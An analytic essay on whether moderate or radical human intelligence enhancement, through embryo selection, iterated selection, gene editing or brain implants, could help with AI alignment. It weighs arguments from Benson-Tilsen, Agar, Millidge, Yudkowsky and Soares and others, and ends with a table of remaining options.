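AI agents already do a large share of the routine work at OpenAI, while people decide what to pursue. This division of labour could make human judgment more valuable for a time. Suppose an alignment project would take people ten years, with eight spent on routine work and two on choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI does the routine work 100 times as fast, the project takes just over two years, nearly all of it spent on human judgment.

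If abler researchers complete the judgment part in 10 per cent less time, they save about ten weeks in either case. That is only 2 per cent of the original ten-year project, but nearly 10 per cent of the shorter one. Once AI is better at judgment too, abler people would no longer speed up the research, though someone would still have to decide whether to trust its results. METR's graders have already seen models improve at designing research.

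Some decisions stay with people for as long as they refuse to hand them over, even if an AI is more able. Before anyone can align an AI with what people intend, people have to settle what they intend, including where they disagree. A legislature can ask an AI to draft a law, but its members still have to vote, and two governments still have to decide whether to sign a treaty. Making these decisions well depends on reasoning, but just as much on trust, patience and knowledge of other people, which companies that rank embryos by predicted IQ do not select for.

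## Whether the choice is really between radical enhancement and none

Even if moderate enhancement were useless against superhuman AI, it wouldn't follow that the choice is between radical enhancement and none. That conclusion also depends on whether radical enhancement would protect people, and the collapse argument has no premise about that.

According to the fourth premise, human ability protects people only if it nearly matches the AI's. Radical enhancement would therefore protect people only if it let them nearly match a superhuman AI and keep up as it improved. Supporters of radical enhancement usually hope for something easier, such as a group of extraordinary people solving alignment while AI development is paused. But if solving alignment counts as protection, the fourth premise is false, and failing to match the AI is no longer a reason to dismiss moderate enhancement. An argument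 that applies the premise to moderate enhancement but not to radical enhancement is inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen's position is more consistent because he judges every method against the level of ability he thinks alignment requires. The case for his position depends heavily on whether the strong methods would work.

### Repeated embryo selection

Using today's best score to choose among ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice many times without waiting for each generation to grow up. Laboratory staff would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make the next batch. Only an embryo from the last batch would become a child. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman described the method in 2009. He developed it with Nick Bostrom in a paper announced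 in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

If every round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 and fifteen would add 105, or seven standard deviations. Real gains would shrink from round to round because the selected embryos would become more alike, leaving less variation to select from. Starting with many unrelated couples would slow this decline.

The main obstacle is that nobody can make working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. A Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016, and the resulting mice were healthy and had young of their own. Human cells have proved much harder. The company Conception reported in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that its staff turn blood cells into stem cells, then grow those into miniature ovaries that contain early eggs. The eggs have begun meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes,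 but are not mature enough to be fertilised.

Sperm research is at a similar stage. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania transplanted human cells into mice, where the cells reached an early stage of sperm production and some began meiosis, but none matured fully.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest step is giving the final cell the right epigenomic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell can have an excellent genome and still fail to develop into a healthy baby if these marks are wrong. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he treats the choice of genome as already solved well enough. His calculation resembles the one for ordinary embryo selection:

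gain in IQ points = 15 × r × s

Here s is how far selection raises the polygenic score, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. He thinks repeated selection could raise the score by ten standard deviations, which would add 50 IQ points if r is one third.

The result depends heavily on r. With Herasight's corrected figure of 0.45, the result would be about 67 points, and with the 0.15 that Lin's team found between twins, it would be about 22. These figures also assume that the score is still predictive ten standard deviations above the mean.

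### Editing many genes at once

Editing could create a favorable combination of genetic variants, while selection depends on one arising by chance. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents' average, and that an embryo with 500 edits would be about 50 points above it. The essay's lead writer co-founded a company that works on gene editing, so these estimates partly reflect a founder's hopes.

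A simple model shows why the number could be so large. In this model, intelligence depends on 10,000 variants, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. People's totals then have a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 units. Changing one variant from subtracting to adding raises the total by 2 units, so 350 changes raise it by 700, which is seven standard deviations. An average person has about 5,000 variants that subtract, so plenty would remain after 350 changes. Such a person never turns up naturally because inheriting that many favorable variants by chance is too unlikely.

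In practice, scientists can make only a few edits. The usual method is to inject an editing tool called CRISPR into a newly fertilised egg. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did this in 2018, and three edited children have been born. The tool has to finish within about a day, before the cell divides. Otherwise, some cells get the change and others don't, and testing a few cells no longer shows what the rest contain. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the limit at about five edits. If 500 edits add 50 points, five would add half a point on average, or somewhat more if scientists chose the variants with the largest effects, but still less than choosing between two embryos would add.

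The essay proposes editing stem cells instead. Scientists could grow the cells, make some edits, discard the damaged cells and repeat the process as many times as necessary. They would then turn one of the edited cells into an embryo. But ordinary human stem cells lose the ability to form a whole organism once they start growing in a dish. In 2023 Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that changing a single building block in one protein produced more powerful stem cells. The plan depends on these cells being able to develop into healthy human babies.

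Medical research is at a much earlier stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is still trying to show that repairing disease genes in embryos does more good than harm. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) analyses the editing of many variants at once, but for disease, not intelligence.

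### Changing adult brains

Benson-Tilsen expects much less from editing the brains of adults. The editing tools would miss many brain cells and damage the DNA in others. Some genes that shape a child's brain are no longer active in an adult, and the periods when a child learns most easily have passed. His optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

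For most people that would be moderate enhancement. Even someone who started at 160 would reach the target of 205 only if the treatment worked as well as its proponent thinks possible. If moderate enhancement is useless, this approach is useless for nearly everyone who might try it.

Electronic methods are further from working. Benson-Tilsen suggests connecting distant areas of the brain with electrodes, and guesses that a major improvement in problem-solving would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and the electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Another idea is to scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. He warns that even partial success could be a big step towards AGI, so the attempt might cause the danger that enhancement is meant to prevent.

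### Predicting people who have never existed

All the genetic estimates rely on data from ordinary people, about 95 per cent of whom have IQs between 70 and 130. Within that range, a given variant seems to have roughly the same effect on IQ whatever other variants a person has. An embryo with hundreds of changes would be far outside that range.

Suppose a polygenic score predicts IQ well up to four standard deviations above the mean, but further increases have no effect. In a study of 400,000 people, only about 13 would have scores that high, too few to reveal that the effect stops there. A scientist who raised an average embryo's score by ten standard deviations would expect a gain of 50 IQ points but get only 20.

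Further changes could also do harm. A critic of these forecasts points out that basketball players who are 2 metres tall have a big advantage over those who are 1.7 metres, but someone 2.6 metres tall would probably struggle to move around the court. Genetic variants linked to intelligence may likewise adjust some property of the brain that has an optimal value. One or two changes would move most people closer to that value, but hundreds might move them past it.

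Editing a variant associated with high IQ may do nothing, because people often inherit that variant together with a neighbouring one that actually affects IQ. This hardly matters when parents choose between embryos, since an embryo with one variant usually has the other. Over repeated rounds of selection, however, such pairs separate, so the genetic score used to compare embryos gradually becomes less accurate.

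Side effects are just as hard to predict. Gusev's 1.4-fold increase in the risk of bipolar disorder came from raising the score for educational attainment by about 1.1 standard deviations. If the risk kept multiplying at the same rate, a rise of ten standard deviations would increase it about 22-fold. I don't trust that number, but it comes from the same kind of extrapolation as the 50 extra points.

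 Editors could also change variants that lower the risk of bipolar disorder, as *How to Make Superbabies* proposes for diseases in general.

The best evidence that large changes are possible comes from farming. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining variants that already existed. But this took many generations, and breeders could see how each one turned out before breeding the next. Modern broiler chickens are also unhealthy, though the essay attributes that to breeders' priorities. Despite its enthusiasm for enhancement, the essay advises against taking the first generation of enhanced children much beyond the natural range.

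### The horse and the Model T

Even if the biology works, Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people could not keep up with unrestrained AI, any more than a horse improved with 1908 technology could have raced a Model T. On If Anyone Builds It, they add that starting work on the horse twenty years before the first mass-market car would not have helped.

They are equally doubtful about brain implants. Screens already deliver information to the brain quickly because human eyes are very good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing skills and beliefs, and nobody knows how the brain stores those. If neuroscientists began to find out, AI researchers might be the first to use the half-understood results.

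Falling AI prices support their view. One of Agar's examples of radical enhancement is an intellect a thousand times faster and more creative than anyone's today. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the cost of achieving a given AI test score falls a thousandfold in about 2.7 years. This is only a rough comparison, because the estimate doesn't cover creativity. But an advantage fixed at conception would have to last more than twenty years before the person could use it.

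If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the gap between humans and superhuman AI is too large for even radical enhancement to let people compete. The collapse argument then leaves either no enhancement or the different response they propose, which is to limit the AI, something people could do without matching its abilities.

### Agar's case for stopping at moderate enhancement

Agar thinks people would have reason to refuse radical enhancement even if it worked. Ben Davies (2016) describes and criticises his argument in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. Agar begins with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into "pod people" who have no emotions and don't miss them. He accepts that life may be fine for a pod person, but thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one. In his view, we should judge such a change by the values we have now, not by those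 we would have afterwards.

Radical cognitive enhancement might have a milder effect of the same kind. A woman whose mind became vastly more powerful could find her husband's conversation childish and her own memories dull. Agar expects that their interests would diverge even if her husband were enhanced too.

Davies doubts these predictions. A woman who loves Bach might come to prefer music that nobody can follow today, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. Very clever people also enjoy food, travel and simple games. He concludes that Agar has found a real risk to relationships, but that a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and preventing human extinction would be large enough.

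Agar also worries that enhancement would never end. If each increase is good for you, you always have a reason to want the next one, and you never settle into a stable adult life. Davies compares this to an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Some people might walk for ever, but most would eventually decide they had gone far enough and put down their towels.

These arguments are about people who change during their lives. They mostly don't apply to the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours, because a child born from an edited embryo has no earlier self to lose touch with. They apply better to adult treatments, but those would leave most people within the human range. Agar's concern about relationships still applies to genetic methods, because parents might find it hard to understand a child seven standard deviations above the mean.

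Another of Agar's objections also applies to edited children. People usually give humans priority over animals, and would save a person before a cat from a burning building. Agar fears that radically enhanced "post-persons" would have a similar claim to priority over everyone else. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people with better moral judgment might decide, as the philosopher Peter Singer has, that humans should treat animals much better, and might then treat ordinary humans well. Neither has any evidence about how such people would behave.

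### Would enhanced people be harder to align than AI?

Beren Millidge expects large-scale genetic enhancement to take at least 40 to 50 years. He estimates, very roughly, that a trillion dollars a year could produce ten million enhanced people each year, about as many as are born in China. He thinks this would recreate the alignment problem in a worse form, because society would soon depend on these people's decisions, and we already know that humans can be selfish, that power tends to corrupt them and that some are skilful liars.

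AI developers also have tools that nobody can use on a person. They can inspect much of what an AI is computing, restore an earlier version, test thousands of copies and retrain the system if it misbehaves. An experiment on enhanced children would take about twenty years to give a result, and every child would be different. If a tenth of them grew up to be brilliant psychopaths, nobody could shut them down the way developers can shut down an AI.

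Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and can usually understand one another's reasoning. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that enhanced people would not need to become vast superintelligences, only capable enough to work out how to build a safe one.

Part of the disagreement is about scale. Millidge discusses millions of people, perhaps with IQs above 300, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean a team one or two steps beyond Einstein. Their reply is strongest for people close to the human range. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that society might be worse at teaching its values to people enhanced well beyond that range, noticing their mistakes or catching their lies.

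Millidge's tools give developers control over an AI, but developers still have to know what to look for. Parents have much less control over their children, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Millidge answers that people learn their best values mainly through language and culture, which AI can learn from too. But it is possible to understand values without caring about them, as a good con man does.

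Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to start with visibly altruistic people also fits badly with the most promising methods, which involve embryos. The plan could work with adults, but an embryo has no past behavior to judge. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could restrict enhancement to good people in any case, and assumes it would be open to all.

### Enhancements that go out of date

Robert Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if enhancement improved as fast as consumer electronics, each group of enhanced people would soon fall behind the next. They could replace a drug with a better one, but they couldn't change the embryo they developed from. The period when people are at their peak relative to others, which now lasts 20 or 30 years, might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. Sparrow thinks people might rationally prefer banning some enhancements to living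 like that.

He says this holds only if progress is fast, people can't update, and much of the benefit comes from being ahead of others. Progress in embryo selection has been fairly slow so far. The expected gain from selecting among ten embryos rose from about 3 points in 2016 to about 7 in 2026, so a child selected in 2016 would be only about 4 points behind one selected now. But a sudden move to hundreds of edits could open a gap of 40 points or more between children born a few years apart.

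Falling behind matters less in alignment research than in a competition for jobs. If a woman solves part of the problem at 30, her solution remains useful after cleverer people arrive. AI, however, could make her work pointless. Sparrow sets aside a runaway acceleration of technology, but his point about updates applies more strongly to AI than to younger people, because her genome stays the same for life while AI companies release better models every few months.

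### Reaching radical ends by moderate steps

In *Weak transhumanism* (2023), Cian Brennan proposes a way around Agar's objections. Each generation would make a moderate improvement and wait until it had become normal before making another. After enough steps, people would be radically enhanced by today's standards, though nobody would have changed radically. Brennan admits that this will disappoint enthusiasts, who would not live to benefit.

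At 7 IQ points a generation, gaining seven standard deviations would take 15 generations, or 375 years if a generation lasts 25 years. At 30 points, it would take four generations, or about a century. Either would be far too slow without an extremely long pause in AI development.

One objection to Brennan's view is that a child born late in the process would receive all the earlier improvements at once, which looks like radical enhancement. He replies that we should compare people with their own baseline, measured at age two or later, so changes made before birth don't count. But by that rule, a child who received all seven standard deviations in the first generation would not have undergone a radical change either. His rule therefore gives no reason to spread the process over centuries.

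A better reason to go slowly is that if each generation moves only a little beyond the last, researchers can check how those people turned out before going further. They never have to predict the effect of a change seven standard deviations outside their data. On this plan, moderate enhancement is the first stage of radical enhancement, so anyone who rejects moderate enhancement gives up the safest route to the radical kind.

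### The options left

At least four options remain, and each requires different beliefs.

| Option | What you would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Moderate enhancement for limited roles | Some useful work doesn't require matching an AI. The gains would reach the people doing it in time, and would help them more than they help those building dangerous AI. |
| Moderate enhancement for reasons unrelated to AI | Better health, learning or attention is good for people, and the method is safe and fair enough to justify its cost. |
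| Radical enhancement during a long pause | Governments can maintain a pause for decades. The biology will work far outside the human range, and the resulting people will be trustworthy and able to solve alignment. |
| No enhancement | Limits on AI, ordinary researchers or trustworthy AI systems offer enough protection, or the danger is small, or enhancement would do more harm than good. |

Drugs and training suit limited roles best because they take effect quickly. An AI company could test whether a short course makes its reviewers catch more errors, and drop the course if it doesn't. Embryo selection suits these roles badly because the children would start work in about 2050 and might choose any career.

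Enhancement for reasons unrelated to AI requires the fewest assumptions. Parents who want to spare a child from diabetes don't need a theory of superintelligence, and an extra year of school can be worth having even if AI does most jobs. These parents do assume that no early catastrophe will keep the child from living long enough to benefit, but most people assume the same whenever they plan for the future.

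Radical enhancement during a pause has the most to offer if alignment is beyond everyone now alive, but many things have to go right. Suppose each of five conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met: the pause holds, scientists complete the methods, their predictions prove correct, the enhanced people are trustworthy, and they solve alignment. If these chances are independent, the plan has a 17 per cent chance of success. That might still justify research, especially if the alternatives look worse, but relying on the plan alone would be reckless.

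People who reject human enhancement, including embryo editing, can still do a great deal about AI by supporting a treaty, funding alignment research or working on proof checkers. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would gladly work with such people to stop the AI race and leave the argument about enhancement until afterwards.
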